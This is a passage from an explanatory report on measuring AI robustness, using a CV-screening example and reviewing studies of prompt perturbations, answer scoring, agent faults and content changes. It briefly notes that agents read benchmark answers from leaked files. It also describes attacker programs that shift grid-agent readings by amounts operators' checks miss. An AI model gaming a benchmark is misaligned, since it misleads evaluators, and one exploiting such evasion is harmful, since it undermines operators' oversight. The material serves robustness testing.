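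In the screening example, suppose the company has a model paraphrase all 500 CVs, and 20 paraphrases accidentally change the right recommendation. The system is right about 90% of the paraphrased CVs, just as it was about the originals. On the 20 CVs whose right recommendation changed, it gives 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, but marking them against the old answers makes 18 wrong and 2 right. The measured total is 0.9 × 480 + 2 = 434 correct answers out of 500. The score therefore appears to drop by 3.2 percentage points, and the system fails a test with a tolerance of 0.03 even though it performs exactly as well as before.

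A check that wrongly rejects every unusual wording makes the system look more robust than it is, because only easy paraphrases remain in the test. Having a model write the paraphrases may have the same effect because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, the model can standardise the language and make questions easier.

### Tests of language models

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the score drop in percentage points for three of them under the most damaging change of each kind.

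| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing, missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters around the prompt affected the two commercial models, both from 2025, far less than the small Llama model, but damage to the words themselves affected all three. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its overall accuracy, but reduced its average drop under three of the most harmful word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Combining changes usually made performance worse, an effect that testing each change separately would have missed. Some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU by about 45%.

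Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of these differences may be run-to-run variation. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, dealt with this by also sending each model the same prompt twice. They gave 11 models four office tasks, such as summarising a support case, based on 420 invented IT problems. GPT-4.1 judged whether a change to the prompt had altered the content of the answer and, if so, whether it had also altered its quality. For most tasks, quality meant things like completeness and faithfulness to the source. The score is:

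1 − (share of answers with changed content) × (share of those with changed quality)

If half the answers change in content and 30% of those also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The measure counts improvements as failures too, so it is closer to output stability than to score stability.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the models averaged 94.3 when the prompt was identical, 85.5 after changes to spelling, punctuation, tone or wording, and 76.3 after changes to the order of the prompt's parts. GPT-5.2 fell only from 93.3 to 90.7 on the first set of changes and to 91.2 on reordering. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.8 to 76.2 and 63.3 respectively. For GPT OSS 120B, the reordering score had a standard deviation of 20.9 points over five runs, so a single run would have been an unreliable measure.

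The order of the answer options also affects models' scores on multiple-choice tests. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) reordered the options to put the right answer in each position in turn. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 75% to 63% with the right answer in one position, but by only 70.5% to 69.5% with it in another. They also asked nine open models the same questions with ten different prompts. Even after they excluded one prompt that lowered every model's accuracy, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst prompts on MMLU-Pro ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points.

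But some of this instability would have occurred even if the input had not changed. When Nalbandyan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the random seed, Llama 3.1 405B, the most consistent of the larger models, gave the same answer in all five runs on only 73.4% of MMLU-Pro questions.

### Is the scoring to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers mark answers. Some compare the probabilities the model gives each option instead of letting it write an answer. Others look for an exact form of words. Under one common rule, "fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". A new prompt can change how a model phrases its answer, so these methods can mark a correct answer as wrong.

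One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers against the reference answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the model judge's.

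In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) found the same problem in 140,000 answers from four models, using five sets of formatting instructions. When Phi-4 had to answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, it put a code marker in front of 85.3% of its answers. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the answers, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Averaged over seven tasks, Phi-4's best and worst formats differed by 76 points, compared with 2.4 points for the larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Mehta cut off every answer after 24 tokens, which must have lowered the scores of formats that asked for reasoning first. Some formats also raised accuracy when nearly all answers were already readable, so scoring problems don't explain all the differences between formats.

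Whether an unreadable answer is a false alarm depends on how it is used. An extra code marker does no harm if a recruiter reads the recommendation. But if the company's software accepts only the exact word "interview", the marker leaves the applicant with no recommendation, and the task score should count that as a failure.

Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring. Nalbandyan and colleagues scored written answers and checked mathematical answers for equivalence, but accuracy on mathematics still varied by 2 to 7.9 points between prompts. Only some of their prompts asked for reasoning, so switching prompts changed how the models worked as well as the wording. Romanou and colleagues asked for the final answer inside a fixed tag and still found losses from typing errors. On programming tasks, word-level damage to the prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because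 the model copied broken words into its code, which then failed to run however it was scored.

The human labels that Hua and colleagues collected are also less reassuring than their conclusion. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA, the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next word, so randomness probably explains little of this variation. Hua and colleagues show that the total score is much more stable than earlier work suggested, but many individual answers still depend on the template.

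Models used as judges can also change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges choose the better of two answers to each of ten questions, using two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are very few, but *JudgeSense* (2026) describes the same risk, that a judge can agree well with people on average while changing its verdict on individual items. It also notes that judges give varying verdicts even when the prompt is identical, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate.

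This is a bigger problem for Bogavelli and colleagues, whose judge had to rate completeness and faithfulness, than for Hua and colleagues, whose judge only compared an answer with a reference. In Hua's study, the judge agreed closely with the students, and replacing it with another model barely changed the results.

These studies suggest that poor scoring causes most of the extreme swings, such as Gemma's 65 points. Even with careful scoring, damaged words still lower scores by several points, and some answers flip between right and wrong in ways the total score doesn't show. The company should read a sample of the answers its scoring program marks wrong before concluding that a layout confused the system.

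### Disturbed readings in a power grid

The screening system handles each CV separately, so an error on one doesn't affect the next, but a system that acts over time changes the situation it will face later. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos studied this in a simulated power grid in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025). Their AI agent had learned by trial and error to prevent overloaded lines, for example by changing how lines connect at a substation. In practice, such an agent would advise a human operator, who checks the grid every five minutes.

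The researchers disturbed the agent's readings of generation, demand and power flow, but left the grid itself unchanged. A false reading could therefore harm the grid only by leading the agent to a different action. They used three programs, which they call perturbation agents:

- The random agent imitates faulty equipment. At each step, with probability p, it picks one reading and either sets it to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. The fault lasts six steps on average, or half an hour.
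- The gradient agent imitates an attacker. It nudges each reading up and down to see how the grid agent's preferences respond, then shifts the readings to make the agent's best action look worse. No reading may move by more than 10%, because earlier work found that grid operators' checks miss changes up to that size. This is an L∞ limit on relative changes.
- The learning agent also imitates an attacker, but it has learned when to strike and how. It can shift readings by up to 10%, or replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number.

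Only the gradient agent always keeps its changes small, that is, within a distance limit. A zero reading from a busy power line is a large error, even if it is realistic.

To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compared the agent's total reward with and without disturbance, and counted how many steps the grid survived. They also counted how often the disturbance changed the agent's action, and scored how similar the new action was to the original. Reward per action showed whether the agent was acting unnecessarily. They averaged the results over 35 simulated episodes of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks).

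The gradient agent changed only 1.7 of the grid agent's actions per 1,000 steps, and the grid agent kept over 90% of its reward and survival time. The random agent with p = 20% changed 6.1 actions, and the grid survived about 95% as long as normal. At p = 100% it changed 33.7, and performance fell further. The learning agent changed 53.4, and total reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal.

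For the CVs, the score can't change by more than the share of flips. In the power grid, changing about 5% of actions removed more than 70% of the reward. One bad action can lead to a blackout, after which the system earns no more reward. A low share of changed actions is therefore weak evidence of robustness in a system that acts over time.

Tjhay and colleagues treat resilience separately, as the ability to recover. They measured how long performance kept falling after a disturbance, how long it took to rise again, and the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance. They also tracked how closely the state of the grid matched its undisturbed state.

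Tjhay and colleagues report that performance fell and recovered more slowly under the gradient agent than under the random one, but their figures support this for only some values of p. The area between the reward curves gives a clearer result, at 9.8 per 1,000 steps for the gradient agent and between 47 and 146 for the random one. However, the area doesn't rise steadily with the amount of disturbance, as it was larger at p = 40% than at p = 100%. By this measure, the learning agent, at 109, was also less harmful than the random agent at p = 40%, although the grid failed far sooner under the learning agent. Measures of recovery therefore need to be read alongside survival time. The paper leaves the question of what values would make such a system safe enough to certify to future work with grid operators.

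## Small changes in the operating context

The software and services around the screening system can change, as can the layout and wording of the text it reads. Suppose the company rebuilds the system as an agent, which works through a task in several steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. For each applicant, it fetches the CV from the recruiter's database, looks up certificates in an online register, reads the recruiter's hiring rules and enters a recommendation. The operating context, c, now includes the database, the register, the rules and the descriptions of how to use the agent's tools. Other organisations run most of these and can change them without asking the company.

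The set of nearby contexts, N(c), is harder to define than a set of image changes because there is no common unit for comparing changes in context, such as a renamed database field and a ten-second delay. In practice, the tester has to define N(c) by listing specific changes, and the set grows quickly if changes can occur together. Ten possible changes, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, of which only ten differ from c by a single change.

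### Formats, faults and content

A format change delivers the same information in another form. For example, the database field "years_experience" might become "yearsExperience", or a date might appear as "3 April 2026" instead of "2026-04-03". A fault is a failure to deliver information, as when the register takes too long to respond, returns an error message or sends only half of an applicant's certificates. A content change alters the information itself. For instance, a hiring rule may be missing or out of date, or the database may contain notes from an unrelated vacancy.

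How a good agent can respond depends on the kind of change. After a format change, it still has all the information it needs. After a short fault, it can try again. If the register is down all day, or the hiring rules omit a requirement, the agent needs another way to find out, such as asking the recruiter. If the register contains a false entry that nothing else contradicts, no agent could get the right answer except by luck. A test of score stability should therefore include a context only if some sequence of actions still leads to the right result, just as it should include a changed input only if the meaning is preserved.

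Some cases fit more than one category. A fault may cut a list of certificates in half, but the remaining half may look like a complete list to the agent. Writing a date as "03/04/2026" is a format change, but Europeans read it as 3 April and Americans as 4 March, so the new format loses information unless the agent knows which convention applies.

### The operational design domain

Engineers who build automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which they intend a driving system to work. For one system, these might be dry motorways in daylight at speeds of up to 100 km/h. The screening company could write a similar description for its agent, which might cover typed CVs in English or German, office jobs, and a register that responds within 30 seconds.

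This domain, written O here, contains every context in which the system should work, however far from the test conditions. N(c) contains the contexts close to the test conditions, some of which may lie outside O. If the register took 28 seconds to answer during the company's tests, a delay of 32 seconds is close to c but outside O. In contexts that belong to both sets, the agent should keep its score. In nearby contexts outside O, it should detect the problem and either stop or pass the case to a person.

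The *AI Assessment Catalog* (2023), a guide to assessing AI applications from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, treats robustness separately from catching errors. Robustness means correctly processing disturbed or unusual inputs, and catching errors means detecting inputs that the system can't process properly. Under this division, a camera system should cope with a slightly dirty lens but report a covered one.

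A task score that counts only right answers penalises an agent for refusing when it should. Suppose the register is down and 60 of the 500 applications depend on it. One agent holds those 60 for a recruiter and gets 396 of the other 440 right. A second agent gets the same 396 right but guesses on the 60, getting 40 right by chance. The first agent scores 0.792 and the second 0.872, so the one that guessed looks more robust. For contexts outside O, the company should therefore report how many cases the agent held back and how accurate it was on the rest. The first agent held back 12% of cases and got 90% of the rest right, while the second held back none and made 20 mistakes on cases it had no basis for deciding.

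In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents don't yet have well-defined operating conditions. An agent may come across web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list, and its surroundings drift as software and users' habits change. The researchers therefore measure how agents behave under specific disturbances, and expect a formal account of operating conditions to develop alongside such measurements. Until then, a company that relies on such results has to check whether the disturbances resemble the ones its own agent will meet.

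### Faults, new formats and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the capped ratio of disturbed to baseline accuracy separately for faults, format changes in the agent's environment, and paraphrases of the task. Paraphrases change the input rather than the operating context, but including them lets readers compare the effects of both kinds of change on the same tasks.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from an airline's customers, and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They ran each task five times under normal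 conditions.

In the fault test, a program between the agent and its tools introduced a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Nine in ten of these faults were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors or network failures. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses.

For the format test, the researchers renamed fields, changed the format of dates, times and numbers, and wrapped the tools' responses in an extra layer of data. In τ-bench, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". On GAIA, the researchers also slightly reworded the questions, for example by adding "please" and "thank you", so the test did not measure the effect of the operating context alone.

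For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. One example was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On τ-bench, the simulated customer wrote in the same style for the rest of the conversation.

The table gives the lowest, highest and median ratios for the 15 models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the averages over both benchmarks come from the university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard.

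| Disturbance | GAIA, range | GAIA, median | Both benchmarks, range | Both benchmarks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.62–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Format changes | 0.91–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases | 0.66–1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 |

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy under faults, and none lost more than 9% of it under format changes. The models differed much more under paraphrasing. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the 15, at 79.2% according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and lost nothing under faults or format changes. Its paraphrase ratio was 0.88, a loss of about 9.5 points. GPT-5.5 had a baseline accuracy of 62.8%, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model, and a paraphrase ratio of 0.91, a loss of nearly 6 points. With a tolerance of 0.03, both models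 would pass the fault test and fail the paraphrase test.

Format changes can lower the performance of some models. On Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, GPT-5.2 has a ratio of 1.000 for faults, 0.894 for format changes and 0.872 for paraphrases, so renamed fields and new time formats lowered its performance almost as much as rewording did.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle technical failures but have trouble with superficial rewording. Most recent models handled paraphrases on τ-bench, and the researchers think this is because an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps compound the misunderstanding.

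The way the researchers produced the faults may also explain part of the contrast. In their published pseudocode, the program that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent sees the fault only if all three attempts fail, so the probability per call is:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls therefore return a fault to the agent, instead of 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls has a 35% chance of seeing at least one fault. It receives truncated, malformed or empty data about once in 500 calls. The high fault ratios show that agents cope with rare faults, most of which come with an error message. This is a much weaker result than coping with failures in a fifth of all calls.

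The paraphrases, on the other hand, may have been harder than the researchers intended. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes formatting artefacts and versions shorter than ten characters. In one published example, the paraphrase changes "3 checked bags" to three bags, so the agent can no longer tell whether to check them in. That example comes from a different paraphrase setting than the main results, but if the paraphrases used for the main results lost similar information, the models would look less robust than they are.

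Weak models can also get high robustness ratios. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives this 2024 model an average robustness of 0.979 and an accuracy of 20.5%, while GPT-5.5 has a robustness of 0.97 and an accuracy of 79.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations of their study. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and a different scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, could give different results. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Their format changes leave out larger disruptions such as database migrations, new versions of a tool's interface and shifting document layouts.

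The team also had to repair its GAIA test after publishing a preliminary version, because agents could read the correct answers in a file or find them on websites that had copied the benchmark. This affects measured robustness as well as accuracy, since an agent that copies an answer takes fewer steps that a disturbance could interrupt. The figures above come from the repaired test.

### Missing, redundant and incorrect information

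Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, also tested agents on changes in content. They altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the information carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of its tools. The request is part of the input, D, and the other three belong to the operating context, c. They altered each in three ways, for a total of 12 kinds of change. A "missing" change removes information the task needs, a "redundant" change adds irrelevant material, and an "incorrect" change introduces an error.

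The researchers used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications. One language model chose and wrote the changes, and another checked that each change kept the goal the same and left at least one way to reach it. If a change removed a necessary fact, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user. Ten models attempted every task once in its original form and once with each of the 12 changes, for a total of 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

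The table shows six of the models and the mean of all ten. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so its scores are average credit out of 100. Toolathlon scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Relative drop | Toolathlon | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
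| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Mean of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same score on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much under small changes in the operating context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of the ten models but also the largest drop, losing nearly half of its score.

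The relative drop is larger on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents, but the mean loss in points is smaller, at 6.6 compared with 15.3. The relative figures on Toolathlon also depend on very few tasks. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative drop there, 55.6%, as its score fell from 16.0 to 7.1. Its original score represents four tasks solved out of 25, and if it had solved three, the same altered score would mean a drop of 41%. Xu and colleagues ran each task only once in each version, so run-to-run variation could easily cause a one-task difference.

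### Why the losses look larger

A mean drop of 21.8% corresponds to a ratio of 0.78, far below the median of 1.00 that Rabanser and colleagues found for faults and format changes on GAIA. The ratio is lower partly because two of the three types of change in *AgentPerturb* remove or falsify information. An agent that receives "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" still has all the information it needs, whereas one whose instructions lack a requirement has to notice the gap and ask. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any of the other 11 kinds of change.

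This can't be the whole explanation, because the most damaging type on APEX-Agents was redundant information, which leaves every necessary fact in place. But the redundant changes were often large. For the user's request, the language model was told to add at least 300 words of plausible backstory, repeat the main requirement, or add a digression. The "incorrect" type also varies in severity. Many of these changes are spelling or naming errors that an agent can recover from, but one pointed the agent to the wrong kind of document. Xu and colleagues had separate results for each kind of change on both benchmarks for only five of the ten models, so the ranking of the changes is less certain than the overall losses.

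The two studies differ less on paraphrases. The median paraphrase ratio of 0.82 on GAIA is a drop of 18%, close to the mean drop on APEX-Agents. The studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds, so neither figure shows which disturbance is worse in general. The screening company's agent will probably handle a renamed field in the recruiter's database better than a missing hiring rule.

### Stable but weak

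Kimi-K3 was the most stable model on APEX-Agents, falling only from 40.0 to 39.0. It was the only one of the ten models whose mean drop on that benchmark was within a tolerance of 0.03. It would still be a poor choice for this work, because seven of the other nine models scored higher on the altered tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol lost about five times as many points but scored 80.6, roughly twice Kimi-K3's score, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.0 even after losing 41 points. Kimi-K3 would therefore be among the first to fail a minimum score.

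Kimi-K3's stability also did not carry over to Toolathlon, where it lost 28.1%. The ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. A result from banking tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in other software, and even weaker evidence of how it will behave in recruitment.

General capability doesn't predict robustness well either. Xu and colleagues compared the drops with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, and the top three lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But the correlation was not statistically significant on either benchmark, and with only ten models, a correlation has to be strong to be significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 53 and 52 on the index, but on APEX-Agents one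 lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose which changes to make to each task, which could conceivably have made them easier for it to handle, although it had no such advantage on Toolathlon.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately as performance improves. Current agents still make many mistakes on realistic tasks. One agent may fail on the same tasks every time, so its users can learn not to give it those tasks, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks in each run.

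### Changes that cause no error message

An agent can tell from a timeout that something has gone wrong, but not from a false tool description. Xu and colleagues looked at 67 changes to tool descriptions for Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 points for removing a tool from the list and 4.3 for adding a fake one. According to one rewritten description, a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. The agent could still have called the tool successfully, but nothing in its environment contradicted the description.

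The numbers behind this comparison are small. A drop of 21.1 points over 19 rewritten descriptions is a net loss of four runs, and the other two figures are a net loss of one run each. Still, editing a tool's description did more damage than removing the whole tool, which is the opposite of what one would expect if damage grew with the size of the change. A list of "small" contexts for N(c) chosen by how much text or software changes may therefore include the most harmful ones.

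The researchers then read the complete records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27, the agent never wrote that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly raised a doubt, and in one it stated the problem clearly but gave up without asking the user. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

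One APEX-Agents task shows how such a failure happens. The agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns $466 million a year. The added value, in millions of dollars, is:

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which suggested that the calculation needed them, but the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

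These 30 runs can't show how often agents notice a problem, because the researchers selected only failures from one model. Agents that noticed a problem and recovered would appear among the successes. The runs do show that an agent's silence is no evidence that its information is sound. If the screening agent can't find a hiring rule, the company would want it to say so before recommending a rejection.

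A disturbance can affect a run even when the run succeeds. For Hunyuan-3-High, the changes raised the average number of tokens per successful run by 73%, although the median hardly moved. A few runs that looped caused most of the increase. These runs still receive full marks on the task score, so a company that pays by the token, or whose applicants are waiting for an answer, should record cost and time along with the score.

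### Rewording, faults and repetition together

Apart from Rabanser and colleagues' small changes to the wording of questions in their format test, both studies disturbed one thing at a time, while in real use a recruiter may phrase a request carelessly on the same day that the register is slow. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes a way to measure such combinations, which he calls the reliability surface:

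R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of P(all k runs succeed), at rewording level ε and fault level λ

Here ε is a severity level, not a distance. At ε = 0.1, the test replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions in a request. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant remarks and mid-request corrections. At λ = 0.2, 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong. The faults include timeouts, out-of-date data and changed field structures, so λ mixes all three kinds of change in context. A run succeeds if it leaves the system in the right final state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, whatever steps the agent took.

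The measure becomes stricter as the number of runs, k, increases. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 of succeeding twice in a row and about 0.43 of succeeding eight times in a row. These probabilities have to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. If the agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds at another 80% of the time, its average success rate is 0.9, but R for two runs is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82 rather than 0.81.

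An ordinary benchmark score is the single point R(1, 0, 0), with one run, no rewording and no faults. Gupta measured six other points, all with k = 2, by combining three levels of rewording with two levels of faults. He reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.88% on the original requests to 88.12% at ε = 0.2, and to 84.0% when faults were also present. GPT-4o reached 88.75% at ε = 0.2, which differs from Gemini's score by one run.

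These numbers come from only 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some are very simple, such as booking a meeting on a given topic at a given time. Both models were already old when the study appeared, so the numbers are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

The reported values are also not fully consistent. A success rate of 96.88% is 155 successes in 160 runs, but 20 tasks, two agent designs and two runs each make only 80 runs per fault level, so the 160 runs must include both levels. Yet Gupta also gives 96.88% as the value of the surface without faults. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall to 84.0% comes from faults and how much from rewording.

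Gupta also tested some of the faults separately, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts, 97.5% with only partial responses, and 93.75% with only rate limiting, where tools refuse calls after too many requests. He concludes that rate limiting does the most harm, but the gap between the best and worst results is four runs out of 80.

He compared two agent designs. The simpler one recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that reviews its own failures before retrying recovered from 35 of 52. Self-review may therefore add steps that can go wrong, although the sample is again small.

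The surface is more useful than these particular measurements because the tester must state how severe the rewording and the faults were and how often the agent had to succeed. The screening company could test its agent at three levels of each disturbance, running each application five times at every combination. For 500 applications, that would take 3 × 3 × 5 × 500 = 22,500 runs and show at which combination the score first falls below the minimum the company has promised.

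Gupta also summarizes the surface as a single number, its volume, which is 0.900 for the simpler design and 0.875 for the other. The volume weights equal areas of the grid equally, so heavy rewording combined with frequent faults counts as much as ordinary conditions, even if that combination almost never occurs.

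## Every change, most changes or the average change

Gupta's single number averages over all the conditions on his grid, but the definition of operational robustness requires a stable score under every permitted change in every nearby context. A system can easily meet one requirement and fail the other, so anyone who claims that a system is robust has to say whether the claim holds for all changes, most changes or only on average.

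To write the three versions compactly, let e(δ, c′) be the difference from the baseline score:

e(δ, c′) = S(f; δ(D), c′) − S(f; D, c)

- Worst-case robustness: |e(δ, c′)| ≤ m for every δ in Δ and every c′ in N(c)
- Probabilistic robustness: P(|e(δ, c′)| ≤ m) ≥ 1 − η
- Average-case robustness: |E[e(δ, c′)]| ≤ m

P is a probability distribution over changes and contexts, E is the average under P, and η is the largest share of changes allowed to exceed the tolerance.

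Suppose CVs come in twenty equally common templates. The screening system gets 450 of the 500 applications right when they use any of nineteen templates, and 350 right when they use the twentieth. It averages 445 right, a score of 0.89, which is a drop of 0.01, so with m = 0.03 it has average-case robustness. It has probabilistic robustness if η is 0.05, but not if η is 0.01. It doesn't have worst-case robustness, because one template lowers the score by 0.20. If half of all applicants used that template, the average score would be 0.80 and the system would fail all three versions. A claim about averages or probabilities therefore means little without the distribution of templates, which a worst-case claim doesn't need.

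The average can also be stable when the system is unstable on every template. If the system gets 480 right on half of the templates and 420 on the other half, the average change is zero, although each template moves the score by 0.06. Probabilistic robustness does limit the average change to at most (1 − η)m + η, because a score can't move by more than 1. This limit is 0.0785 for m = 0.03 and η = 0.05.

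### One change for everyone, or the worst change for each

"The worst case" can mean two things when a test contains many tasks. Let s(x, δ) be 1 if the system is right about case x after change δ, and 0 if it is wrong. A tester can look for the single change that most lowers the total score, or choose the worst change afresh for each case:

Shared worst case = min over δ of (1/n) Σₓ s(x, δ)

Separate worst case = (1/n) Σₓ min over δ of s(x, δ)

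Suppose a system gets 450 of 500 CVs right, and each of ten templates makes it fail on a different ten of those 450. If the tester applies any one template to every CV, the system gets 440 right and scores 0.88. If the tester gives each CV the template that harms it most, the system fails on 100 more CVs than before and scores 0.70. Choosing the worst template separately for each CV can never give a higher score than applying the single worst template to all of them.

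A new release of the PDF software affects every applicant in the same way, so the shared worst case fits it. Applicants choose their own layouts and attackers choose their own tricks, so the separate worst case fits them. The definition's δ(D) covers both, because δ can apply one change to the whole set or a different change to each case. Nalbandyan and colleagues compared shared changes when they measured the gap between a model's best and worst prompts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treated cases separately by requiring all 24 answers to a question to agree.

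The separate worst case gets worse as the tester tries more changes. Say a system passes a task under each of ten paraphrases with probability 0.98, independently. The probability that it passes all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Consistency across paraphrases depends on how many are tested. A system with an independent 98% chance of passing each paraphrase of a task would pass about 490 of 500 tasks under any one paraphrase, but would pass all ten paraphrases on only about 409. With a hundred paraphrases, its chance of passing them all on a given task falls to 13%. A score based on the worst change for each task therefore can't be interpreted without the number of changes tested.

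The share of tasks the system passes under all ten paraphrases also depends on how much the failures overlap. It is 98% if the system always fails the same 2% of tasks, but only 80% if no task fails under more than one paraphrase. Real models probably lie between these extremes, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found much more agreement than independent answers would produce. Run-to-run variation alone could produce the 82%, so the tester should repeat the original task ten times for comparison.

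### What random testing can show

To establish a worst-case claim, the tester has to try every permitted change or prove that none can cause a failure. Trying every change is feasible when the list is short. Testing 20 templates with each of 500 CVs takes 10,000 runs, if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Adding ten optional typing errors, in any combination, raises this to over 10 million.

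Claims about averages and probabilities need only a random sample from the stated distribution. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in N independent draws is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

So if 3,000 random perturbations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With one failure, the limit is about 0.16%. For systems built on language models, *Lumos* (2025) describes the general procedure of drawing prompts independently, counting the acceptable answers and calculating a range for the true rate. Earlier certifiers calculated that range with the Clopper–Pearson interval. The formula above is the one-sided form of that interval for zero failures.

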